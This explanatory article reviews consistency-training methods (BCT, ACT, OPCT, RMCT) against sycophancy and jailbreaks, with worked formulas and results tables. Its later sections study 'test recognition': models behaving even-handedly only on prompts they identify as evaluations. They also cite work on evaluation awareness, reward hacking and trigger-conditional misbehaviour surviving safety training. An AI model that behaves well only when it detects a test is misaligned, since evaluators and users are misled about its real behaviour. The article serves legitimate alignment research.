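# Does consistency training remove unseen biases, or teach models to recognize the tests?

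## Consistency training and the biases it targets

Consistency training is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model (adjusting its weights after the main training) with the aim that it responds similarly to prompts that differ only in ways that should not affect the response. Researchers have used it mostly against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, and against jailbreaks, in which extra text around a harmful request gets a model to comply.

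One question, asked twice, shows the kind of fault involved. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a multiple-choice question about oil spills and the nutrients available to plants. In outline, the two versions went like this:

- Without a hint: the question and its answer options. The model reasoned that oil spills usually leave fewer nutrients available, and chose A.
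- With a hint: the same question and options, plus a remark in the style of "I believe the answer is B". The model now reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance, and chose B.

The remark contains no information about oil or plants, the model's reasoning does not mention it, and each answer looks sensible on its own. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is typical of sycophancy: someone who evaluates one response at a time may find every response coherent, and can detect the fault only by comparing responses to related prompts.

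The irrelevant feature can be something other than a hint about the answer, such as the industry a company belongs to. In an invented case, a company learns from its own tests that a product can cause serious harm, waits three months before telling the regulator, and keeps selling in the meantime. Two prompts describe this misconduct and ask the model to rate its seriousness from 1 to 10, but one is about a drug company and the other about an AI company. Suppose the model gives the drug company an 8 and the AI company a 5, adding that safety findings in a young field take time to confirm. A user who asked only about the AI company would get a measured-sounding answer and have no reason to suspect that the industry had affected the score. This matters to anyone who relies on AI systems for judgments about AI, such as a journalist checking a laboratory's record or an official comparing incident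 reports.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) report evidence of a related bias. They ran a preregistered experiment in which 21 models from seven AI companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own developer's controversies more favourably than other companies', but the experiment found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. It compared AI companies with one another, not with drug companies, so the result makes the invented case plausible without establishing it. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, about work by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, describes a similar sensitivity to authorship, in which a detail as small as the author's nationality can push a model toward biased reasoning.

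### Cues, test pairs and held-out biases

A *cue* is a feature of the prompt that pulls the model toward one answer without giving valid evidence for it. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives three examples: a user's stated belief, an earlier answer in the same conversation, and worked examples that all carry the label of the cued option. The cued answer can still be correct, since a user who believes the answer is B may well be right.

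The *clean prompt* is the question without the cue, and the *cued prompt* is the same question with it. A *test pair* is two prompts that differ only in the cue or the framing. The model receives them in separate conversations, so it can't compare them and make its answers agree. The oil-spill pair includes a clean prompt, but the company pair doesn't, because "drug company" is no more neutral than "AI company".

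In this literature, a *bias* is the tendency of one type of cue to shift a model's answers. Chua and colleagues assembled nine biases but trained on only one, the suggested answer. Some of the others look nothing like a user's opinion. In one, a black square appears next to the correct option in every worked example but next to a wrong option in the real question. In another, the prompt contains a pointless fact about the first letter of option B. In a third, a wrong answer is placed in the model's own side of the conversation, and the model is then asked for an explanation.

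A *held-out bias* is a type of bias absent from training. New questions with the familiar cue do not count, and neither do new wordings of that cue. Chua and colleagues held out question sets as well as bias types, so their test on the black squares, for example, uses both an unfamiliar cue and unfamiliar questions. They did this because developers can hardly predict which biases a deployed model will meet. Much of the interest in the method comes from experiments in which training on one bias also weakened others.

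### Measuring a bias

The usual measure is the *biased reasoning rate*, or BRR. Write $x$ for the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ for the cued prompt and $w$ for the wrong option that the cue favours. Then

$$\mathrm{BRR} = P(\text{answer} = w \mid \tilde{x}) - P(\text{answer} = w \mid x),$$

where $P$ is the share of questions on which the model picks $w$. The subtraction matters because a model sometimes picks $w$ by ordinary error. In their evaluation Chua and colleagues always point the cue at a wrong option, so that a model cannot agree with it merely by knowing the answer.

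An invented calculation: on 200 clean questions a model picks the option $w$ 20 times, or 10 percent. With the cue it picks $w$ 90 times, or 45 percent. The BRR is 35 percentage points. After training, the model picks $w$ on 34 of the cued questions, or 17 percent, which leaves a BRR of 7 points. The *BRR ratio* is the rate after training divided by the rate before:

$$\text{BRR ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{BRR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{BRR}_{\text{before}}} = \frac{7}{35} = 0.2.$$

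A ratio of 1 means no change, 0.2 means training removed 80 percent of the measured bias, and anything above 1 means the bias grew.

That calculation assumes a clean rate of 10 percent both times. Chua and colleagues subtract the original model's clean rate throughout, including for the trained model. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the BRR with both probabilities from the same model. If training had also raised the model's own clean rate to 12 percent, this second convention would give a BRR of 5 points and a ratio of about 0.14. The ratio would look better only because the trained model made more errors on clean prompts.

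Some biases do not favour a particular option. For one of these, Chua and colleagues count how often the model changes a correct answer after the user asks "Are you sure?", and they take zero as the baseline.

The BRR is also a difference between averages, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a cue made a model switch toward the cued option on half the questions and away from it on the other half, the BRR would be zero even though every answer had changed. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore count the switches in each direction question by question in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*.

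### Training on the model's own clean answers

The variants of consistency training share a skeleton. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, describe it by the change to the prompt, the quantity that should stay the same, and a measure of disagreement. For a clean and a cued prompt the general objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, d\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)\big].$$

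Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $f_\theta$ is the quantity that should agree (such as the output text or an internal state), $d$ measures disagreement, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pairs. In the formulas below, $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$.

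The oldest of the methods described here is *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced. It works on output text and has three steps:

1. Give the original model the clean prompt and sample a response $y$, including its step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add to the question a cue toward an answer option picked at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce $y$ in response to the cued prompt.

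The last step minimizes the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x),$$

in which $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response (a word or a piece of one), $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and the sign $\sim$ means "sampled from". The loss is small when the model, with the cue in front of it, still gives high probability to each token of the answer it gave without the cue. In the oil-spill case the cued prompt contains "I believe the answer is B" and the target text is the earlier reasoning that ends in A.

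Chua and colleagues used 10,000 such prompt-response pairs, half with written-out reasoning and half with a direct answer. They had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the cue, added a negated version, and varied where the cue appeared in the prompt. They also included 10,000 examples of general instruction-following, again with responses from the model being trained, because a model that learns to disregard a user's remark might also learn to disregard a user's instructions.

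BCT does not require knowing the correct answer. If the original model wrongly answers A to the clean prompt, BCT trains it to answer A to the cued prompt too. Because the procedure copies mistakes along with good behaviour, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe it as making existing good behaviour more robust rather than teaching new good behaviour. For Chua and colleagues, much of the appeal is that the method needs no labels. On hard questions, a human judge may be unable to check every step of an argument and may reward a persuasive false one. Comparing the arguments a model gives in two contexts can be much easier than deciding whether either is correct.

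Chua and colleagues chose the cued option at random, so some training cues point to the right answer. They did this to keep the model's reasoning uncorrelated with the cue. If every training cue pointed to a wrong option, a model could lower its loss by steering away from whatever the user suggests, which would be a new bias.

The target responses have to come from the model being trained. Irpan and colleagues warn against reusing an older model's responses. The older model may be less capable, so that imitating it makes the new model less capable too, and its responses may follow guidelines that the developer has since revised.

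### The self-training control

Fine-tuning a model on its own output may change its answers even if no cue appears anywhere in the data. To separate that effect from the effect of consistency, Chua and colleagues run a *self-training control*: the same kind of fine-tuning, with the model's own clean answers as targets, but on clean prompts. In the formula for BCT, $x$ simply replaces $\tilde{x}$:

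$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}).$$

They keep the total number of tokens and the mix of reasoned and direct answers the same as for BCT.

Suppose that in the invented example the control leaves a BRR of 28 points, a ratio of 0.8, while BCT leaves 7. BCT then removed 28 points, but 7 of those would have disappeared without any cue in the data, so only the other 21 are evidence for consistency training. Comparing BCT with the original model alone would credit consistency training with all 28. For paired methods, Imran and colleagues build an equivalent control by training for agreement between two copies of the same clean prompt, which keeps the procedure the same but removes the cue.

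### Matching internal states

*Activation consistency training* (ACT), from Irpan and colleagues, moves the comparison inside the network. A language model of the current kind passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer adds to a running list of numbers for that token, known as the residual stream. ACT pulls these numbers on the cued prompt toward the numbers that the original model had on the clean prompt:

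$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\| h_{\theta,\ell,t}(\tilde{x}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The symbol $h_{\theta,\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, and the squared double bars give the squared distance between the two activation vectors. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ fixes the clean activations as a target, so training changes only how the model processes the cued prompt. ACT uses no response text.

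The two prompts have different lengths, so a rule has to settle which tokens to compare. Irpan and colleagues first tried all positions, but training became unstable. They now average over the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. One of their cued prompts opens with the claim that a math expert usually answers (B) and then asks for 2 + 2. The shared ending includes the sum and its options, which leaves plenty of tokens to compare. If the claim came after the options, the shared ending would shrink to whatever followed the claim, possibly just a single marker that closes the prompt.

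*Attention consistency training* (AttCT), from Gautam and colleagues, instead matches where each attention head (a component that draws information from earlier tokens) directs its weight on the tokens shared by the clean and cued prompts. It minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two attention patterns. This divergence is a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

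### Correcting what the model writes under a cue

BCT prepares its target texts once, before training starts, so the model practises on responses that it might never produce by itself when a cue is present. Han and colleagues proposed *on-policy consistency training* (OPCT), in which the model writes responses with the cue present and training corrects them. "On-policy" means the training text comes from the model in its current state.

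The method begins with two identical copies of the model. The student copy receives the cued prompt and samples a response. The frozen teacher copy receives the clean prompt and writes nothing; it only supplies the probability it would have given to each token of the student's response. For token $t$ the difference is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}),$$

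and training minimizes the average of these differences over the student's own responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPCT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\Big[\sum_t \delta_t\Big].$$

This quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the student's distribution over responses to the cued prompt equals the teacher's over responses to the clean one. Suppose the student writes "B" as its final answer, and it gave that token probability 0.6 where the teacher would have given it 0.1. Then $\delta_t = \log(0.6/0.1) \approx 1.8$, and the update makes "B" less likely at that point. Like BCT, the procedure needs no correct answers, because the teacher is the same model without the cue.

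### Matching how often an outcome occurs

BCT, ACT and OPCT constrain more than the final answer. The BCT target never mentions the cue, because the model wrote it in response to a prompt without one. A response to a cued prompt that said "the user suggests B, but the evidence points to A" would therefore raise the loss, even though a person monitoring the model would want to see that statement. Imran and colleagues designed *rate matching consistency training* (RMCT) to remove this pressure against mentioning the cue by comparing only how often a chosen outcome occurs.

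For each prompt the model samples $N$ responses, 128 in their experiments. A simple classifier $T(x, y)$ returns 1 if response $y$ shows the outcome, here the choice of the cued option, and 0 if it does not. The rate for a prompt is

$$p_x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T(x, y_i).$$

With one clean and one cued prompt, the clean rate serves as the target, $p_{\text{ref}}$. Each response $y_i$ to the cued prompt then earns the reward

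$$r_i = -\,(p_{\tilde{x}} - p_{\text{ref}})\,\big(T(\tilde{x}, y_i) - p_{\tilde{x}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the gap that training should close, and the second is positive if this response pushed the cued rate up and negative if it pushed the rate down. Imran and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the cued option in 40 percent of responses with the cue and 5 percent without, a gap of 0.35. A response that picks the cued option gets a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and one that picks another option gets $-0.35 \times (-0.4) = +0.14$. Reinforcement learning makes responses with higher rewards more likely, so it shifts the model away from the cued option. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero and training stops shifting the model.

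The reward formula does not include the reasoning in a response, so a model earns the same reward whether it discusses the user's hint at length or never mentions it, provided it ends on the same option. Imran and colleagues caution that if nearly every sampled response that mentions the cue also follows it, training the model not to follow the cue also trains it not to mention it.

RMCT's general formula takes any set of related prompts and can set $p_{\text{ref}}$ to a value other than a clean rate, such as the mean of the prompts' rates. A trainer could therefore apply RMCT to the two companies, pulling the rates of harsh verdicts on the drug company and the AI company toward their average without treating either prompt as neutral.

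## Three rules a model could learn from the same training

Every method described so far trains a model to treat certain prompts alike, but a model can learn to do this in more than one way. Suppose that after training it answers A to the oil-spill question whether or not the user adds "I believe the answer is B". That result is consistent with three different rules. The model may have learned to ignore irrelevant remarks of any kind, or only to give little weight to sentences that sound like that one. Or it may answer even-handedly when a prompt looks like an exam question with a hint attached, but still agree with users everywhere else.

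A simplified formula makes the difference exact. A model in effect gives every answer option a score, and a higher score means a more probable answer. If a cue simply adds to the scores, the trained model's score for option $a$ is

$$s(a \mid \tilde{x}) = s_0(a \mid x) + \lambda\, e(a),$$

where $s_0(a \mid x)$ is the original model's score on the clean prompt, $e(a)$ is the push that the cue gave option $a$ before training, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of that push that survives. Before training $\lambda$ is 1. When $\lambda$ is 0, the cue has no effect. The competing explanations are claims about what $\lambda$ depends on:

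- Under *general invariance*, $\lambda$ is 0 for any feature that gives no valid evidence, in whatever form it comes. A user's guess, a black square and the industry of a company all lose their effect.
- Under *cue discounting*, $\lambda$ depends on the text of the cue. It is close to 0 for text that resembles the trained cue and rises toward 1 as the resemblance fades.
- Under *test recognition*, $\lambda$ depends on the whole prompt. It is 0 if the model identifies the prompt as training or test material, and 1 otherwise.

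For identification in this sense, it is enough that some internal signal differs between exam-like prompts and others and controls how much the cue affects the answer. The model need not think explicitly about tests or intend to deceive. A model could also follow a mixture of these rules, such as discounting familiar hints only in exam-like prompts.

### The same loss under each rule

Each cued training prompt is training material and contains an irrelevant feature with the trained cue's wording, so all three rules set $\lambda$ to 0 there and produce the same answers. If the original model gives A a probability of 0.8 on the clean oil-spill question, the trained model gives A the same probability on the cued version under any of the rules. When BCT's target is the bare answer "A", the loss is therefore $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ in each case. Over many sampled targets, 0.8 gives the lowest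 average loss because it matches the probability that produced the targets. RMCT does not separate the rules either, since its rewards fall to zero once the cued and clean rates match, whichever rule made them match.

ACT leaves less room for test recognition because it also compares internal states, but it doesn't rule it out. The lettered options appear in the clean prompt too, so the activations that ACT uses as its target already represent the exam-like format. A weight change that makes the model ignore the hint whenever it detects that format could bring the ACT loss close to zero.

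The three rules lead to different behavior on other prompts. For example, a student might paste in a paragraph arguing that oil spills feed plants, mention being rather proud of the argument, and ask the model to check it. This prompt has no lettered options and no sentence of the form "I believe the answer is". Under general invariance, the model criticizes the paragraph as firmly as it would without the remark. Under cue discounting, the result depends on how closely the remark resembles a hint from training. Under test recognition, the old bias returns in full because nothing about the request looks like a test.

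### What a model can recognize in one prompt

A model receives the two prompts of a test pair separately in both training and testing, so it can only "recognize a test pair" by recognizing a single prompt as typical of such pairs.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from real use, then had a larger model classify the small models' reasons. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90 percent of the reasons concerned formatting, such as multiple-choice framing and sterile wording, or made-up names and other artificial details. At around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60 percent, and about 35 percent of the reasons came from recalling a known benchmark or inferring what the prompt was for. A model's stated reasons may not match its computation,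 but an analysis of which input tokens drove the verdict in two of the models gave consistent results.

In prompts built to measure consistency, several features could serve as giveaways:

- Stock wording. Even 64 paraphrases of "I believe the answer is B" are variants of one sentence.
- Multiple-choice format, with lettered options and an instruction to pick one.
- An oddly placed hint. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue in their main experiments before the question, so the user guesses the answer before asking anything.
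- Swapped names. A story about a drug company that becomes a story about an AI company by changing a few nouns may lack the details that a real case would have.
- An artificial dilemma. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that this kind of giveaway may be unavoidable. Many of the risks that the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which companies probably do not yet deploy models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test.

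### How a small measured gap can hide a large one

Suppose a model follows test recognition and recognizes a share $r$ of the prompts in some setting. On those prompts its bias gap (the difference that the cue or framing makes, in percentage points) is zero, and on the rest it is $b$. An evaluator who averages over all the prompts then measures

$$r \times 0 + (1-r) \times b = (1-r)\,b.$$

Let $b$ be 20 points. If the model recognizes 95 percent of the prompts in test pairs, the measured gap is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ point. If it recognizes 30 percent of prompts in ordinary use, the gap there is $0.7 \times 20 = 14$ points. An evaluator who knew the gap was 20 points before training would report a 95 percent reduction, while users would get a 30 percent reduction.

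A model that never recognizes a test and has a gap of 1 point everywhere would also produce a measured gap of 1 point, and slightly imperfect general invariance would look roughly like this. The test result alone can't distinguish $r = 0.95$ and $b = 20$ from $r = 0$ and $b = 1$. The calculation also assumes that $b$ is the same in both settings. If the cues in ordinary conversation are weaker than those in the tests, 14 points is too high.

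### The argument for worry

The case for taking test recognition seriously rests on four premises:

1. The loss constrains a model's behaviour only on the training prompts.
2. A model can tell those prompts from ordinary ones.
3. Once behaviour on the training prompts is consistent, no gradient (the signal that tells the training procedure how to change the weights) remains to correct behaviour elsewhere.
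4. The pressure that created the bias may still sustain it wherever consistency training does not reach.

If all four hold, a model can pass every consistency test that resembles its training and stay biased in ordinary use.

The formulas show that the loss covers only the training prompts. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update computed on an exam question also changes how the model handles a letter or a news story. The loss does not determine whether that change removes the bias there. This means that the model's behaviour on other prompts is unconstrained, not that it stays the same.

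There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use in general. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The chance that a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. In each commercial model family, the newest model did best. The models also produced many false alarms. In a separate comparison, they labeled genuine coding sessions "evaluation" 41 to 60 percent of the time, depending on which company's model had produced the session. If those rates carried over to the example above, the gap in ordinary use would be 8 to 12 points instead of 14.

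Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show whether a model considers the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fills part of that gap with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In all six open-weight models tested, a probe at the best layer separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. So these models contain the signal that a test-recognition rule needs. Neither study used consistency-training prompts or showed that consistency training makes a model's answers depend on that signal.

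The claim that the gradient vanishes holds exactly for RMCT's consistency reward and on average for BCT at its lowest loss. Elstner, a co-author of the RMCT work, raised the same concern in an online comment about training models to ignore signs of evaluation, writing that a model that treats every training prompt as a test leaves the training with "no gradient". Further training on the same prompts will therefore not repair a model that has learned test recognition, though a model may not learn it in the first place. There is a gradient while the model is still inconsistent, and if a broad change is the easiest way to lower the loss, the bias elsewhere will shrink before the gradient vanishes.

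Some biases are sustained by much more pressure than others. If human raters reward answers that agree with them, and a developer continues that training alongside consistency training, a model that is even-handed only on consistency prompts would satisfy both objectives. No rater rewards a model for following the black squares, and it is hard to name any other comparable pressure. That habit looks more like a by-product of learning to continue patterns. Many biases in the literature also lack such pressure, which is a fair objection to the argument.

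That objection is weaker than it seems, because a learned behaviour can persist when nothing in training reinforces it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, which is known to make models misbehave well outside coding. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Even with the full 10,000, models could look well behaved on the standard evaluation questions and still misbehave when a prompt had code-like features, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. The bad behaviour survived because the chat examples did not cover the kind of prompt on which the models had learned it.

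Consistency training can also strengthen a bias. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy. None of the three rules describes that increase, because each assumes that training at least removed the bias on the training prompts.

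### Would a small fine-tune learn a gate?

Test recognition requires a gate, a mechanism that turns off the cue's effect on some prompts and leaves it on for others. A broad discount seems simpler. Gupta et al. and Imran et al. both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Those additions might be too small to implement a gate.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give this objection some support in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, and examined how a LoRA addition to a single layer changed the activations. The addition pushed the activations along almost the same line on training examples and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Its effect therefore hardly depended on the prompt, whereas a gate's effect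 would.

But Wang and colleagues also trained a constant vector to produce conditional behaviour, in which the model takes risks only when the prompt contains a trigger. The vector worked almost perfectly on new examples of the kind used in training. They tentatively suggest that it changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, and so has an effect only when the trigger is present. Making behaviour conditional can therefore be a simple change if the original model already represents the condition, and the probe results indicate that models represent whether a prompt looks like a test.

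Research on narrow fine-tuning is similarly divided. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of a fine-tune that causes broad misbehaviour, to see whether training could reach a different solution. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss, which suggests that the broad change was the easy one to learn. Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour clearly depended on a cue in the prompt when the training data contained a contrast. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

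Whether the training data reward a distinction may therefore matter more than the size of the fine-tune. The general instructions in BCT's training mix could reward one. If an instruction includes a user's opinion, the opinion may already have influenced the target response, in which case training rewards the model for staying biased on ordinary requests. Most instructions in such collections are plain tasks, so the effect is probably small.

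Varied training data should make recognition harder, since a gate that has to cover many kinds of prompt loses its advantage over a broad change. Chua and colleagues found that varying the wording of the cue helps. The average BRR ratio on held-out biases was 0.80 with a single wording and 0.63 with paraphrases. But every training question was still multiple-choice, as in the studies by Gupta and colleagues and by Imran and colleagues, so a gate that responds to lettered options would have worked on all of these training sets.

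Changing the surface of a prompt may not be enough either. Singh and Chaudhary took 200 prompts that their models had confidently classified as evaluations and rewrote them to remove the tell-tale phrases. The classification changed in only 48 percent of cases on average. Also altering the models' internal activations raised this to about 70 percent.

### What each rule predicts

If an unfamiliar type of bias shrinks in a multiple-choice test, that counts against a narrow form of cue discounting. It doesn't show whether the model learned general invariance or test recognition, because both predict that result. To separate those two, an evaluator has to measure bias outside the multiple-choice format.

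General invariance predicts that a bare hint loses its influence even when it is correct, because the hint gives no reason for its answer. General invariance differs from cue discounting when the user adds a valid reason. A generally invariant model should still respond to the reason, but a model that discounts text resembling the hint may disregard the reason too.

| Prompt | General invariance | Cue discounting | Test recognition |
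|---|---|---|---|
| New wording of the trained cue, in a test-like prompt | Small gap | Small gap for close wordings, larger for distant ones | Small gap |
| New type of bias, in a test-like prompt | Small gap | Gap shrinks only as far as the new cue resembles the trained one | Small gap |
| Correct cue | Bare hint loses influence; a valid reason keeps it | Hint loses influence, and a reason phrased like it may too | Hint loses influence in test-like prompts and keeps it elsewhere |
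| Natural prompt that does not look like a test | Small gap | Small gap if the cue resembles the trained one, otherwise close to the original gap | Original gap |

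## Biases left out of training: evidence of transfer

Most of the published evidence concerns new types of bias in test-like prompts. It needs careful reading, because researchers use "held-out" for different things. An evaluator can change any of these between training and testing:

- *The questions.* The cue stays the same, but the questions come from other datasets. A gain here rules out memorized answers and little else.
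- *The wording of the cue.* After training on "I believe the answer is B", the model might meet "My observations typically align with B".
- *The type of bias.* After training on users' opinions, the model might meet the black squares. Only this is a held-out bias in the strict sense.
- *The kind of failure.* After training against jailbreaks, the model might face a test of sycophancy.

Gautam and colleagues report a "held-out" BRR ratio of 0.019 for AttCT, averaged over five models. Gupta and colleagues point out that this ratio covers new questions with the trained cue templates, not new types of cue. A ratio that low would mean that almost none of the bias remained, but only for the trained cues.

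| Study | In training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | A user's suggested answer | Questions and eight types of bias |
| Imran and colleagues | An argument for a wrong option | Questions and five types of bias |
| Irpan and colleagues, sycophancy | A user's suggested answer | Questions |
| Irpan and colleagues, jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside jailbreak text | Requests and some of the jailbreaks |
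| Gautam and colleagues, personas | Facts about one person | 43 other people |
| Gautam and colleagues, cross-failure | One kind of failure | Other kinds of failure |

### Nine biases in GPT-3.5

The original result comes from Chua and colleagues, who first posted it in 2024. They trained GPT-3.5 against only one bias, suggested answers, using questions from three collections of science and reasoning problems. For most biases, they tested it on 600 questions from four other collections. They repeated the fine-tuning eight times on the same data and averaged the results.

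The table gives the BRR in percentage points for the original model, the self-training control and the BCT model. The last column is the control rate minus the BCT rate.

| Bias | What pushes the model | Original | Control | BCT | BCT ratio | Control minus BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user suggests an option | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 | 13 |
| Are you sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 | 22 |
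| Post hoc | A wrong answer stands in the model's own turn | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 | 7 |
| Wrong few-shot | A worked example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 | 18 |
| Wrong argument | The prompt includes reasoning for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 | 13 |
| Black squares | A square marks the right option in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 | 13 |
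| Hindsight | Outcomes match the quality of the bets in the examples, but not in the question | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 | 8 |
| Distractor fact | A pointless fact mentions one option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 | 6 |
| Positional | Two texts to compare swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 | −1 |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 | 11 |

BCT reduced the trained bias by 86 percent and the held-out biases by 37 percent on average. The average held-out BRR fell by 16 points, from 43 to 27. The control, self-training without any cue, lowered it by 5 points, to 38. The other 11 points, about two thirds of the reduction, therefore come from pairing cued prompts with clean answers. The proportion is about the same for the trained bias, at 13 of 20 points. BCT outperformed the control on every held-out bias except the positional one, and each of these differences is statistically significant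 (p < 0.001).

Comparing BCT with the control also changes which biases look like successes. BCT ended 13 points below the control on both the wrong argument and the black squares, although the ratio of 0.89 for the wrong argument looks close to a failure and the ratio of 0.41 for the squares looks far better. Self-training without a cue raised the wrong-argument bias from 67 to 72 points, but it lowered the black-squares bias by 18 points, more than half of the 31-point drop under BCT.

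Chua and colleagues suggest a reason for each of the two weakest results. A wrong argument can lead the model to copy flawed reasoning, whereas the other cues plausibly work by anchoring it on an option. The positional bias has no cue text that a model could learn to ignore. It would also be hard to train against directly with BCT, because every prompt has to present the two texts in some order, so there is no clean version to use.

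They found no obvious pattern in the rest. They consider the wrong few-shot and post hoc cues perhaps the most similar to the trained one, because both present a particular option as correct. But the wrong few-shot bias had the best ratio of all the held-out biases, and the post hoc bias had one of the worst. The "Are you sure?" bias still fell by two thirds, although its cue names no option.

Much of this transfer depended on paraphrasing the training cue. The control, trained without any cue, had an average held-out ratio of 0.88. BCT's ratio was 0.25 below the control's when the cue was paraphrased, but only 0.08 below when it had a single wording. The amount of cued data mattered much less. A model that saw 2,000 cued examples among 100,000 training examples still reached 0.66. The effect also carried over from direct answers in training to written-out reasoning in testing, with a ratio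 of 0.70.

BCT also reduced biased reasoning that was internally coherent. The researchers read 971 responses to questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, without knowing which model had written them. They found coherent but biased reasoning that supported the wrong answer in 27.2 percent of the original model's responses, 21.9 percent of the control's, and 15.1 percent of the BCT model's.

One further test went beyond biases toward a particular answer. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each question and measured how much the model's answers varied across them. Their measure was the entropy

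$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of the paraphrases on which the model gives answer $a$. If all ten versions get the same answer, $H$ is 0 bits; an even split between two answers gives 1 bit. The original model averaged 1.01 bits, and both the BCT model and the control averaged 1.10. GPT-4 managed 0.76, so there was room to improve. The phrasing of a question is as irrelevant to its answer as a user's guess, and general invariance in its full form predicts that this variation would shrink too. It did not.

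### Training on an argument instead of an opinion

Imran and colleagues used six of the same nine biases but trained on a different one, the wrong argument. A separate model wrote a short case for a wrong option, and the prompt presented it as someone else's argument that the user had read. The five held-out biases were the suggested answer, the distractor fact, the post hoc answer, the black squares and the wrong few-shot examples. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Before training, the two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered only 13 and 11 percent of them correctly.

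They measured how often adding the cue switched an answer from some other option to the cued one. On the trained bias, BCT and RMCT both reduced this rate significantly, and BCT reduced it more. The results on the held-out biases depended on the model:

- On Llama, the two methods produced equivalent and significant reductions on average.
- On GPT-OSS, BCT's average was statistically indistinguishable from the untrained model's, mainly because the post hoc bias grew significantly. RMCT did reduce the average.

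The post hoc bias was the only one in this set that spans several turns of conversation. Why BCT strengthened it remains unexplained. BCT may teach a model to disregard the user's remarks, which would not help when the planted wrong answer is in the model's own turn. That would explain why BCT failed to reduce the bias, but not why the bias grew. When Imran and colleagues trained on wrong arguments and wrong few-shot examples together, the two methods reduced the remaining biases by similar amounts, so BCT's disadvantage may depend on which cues are used in training.

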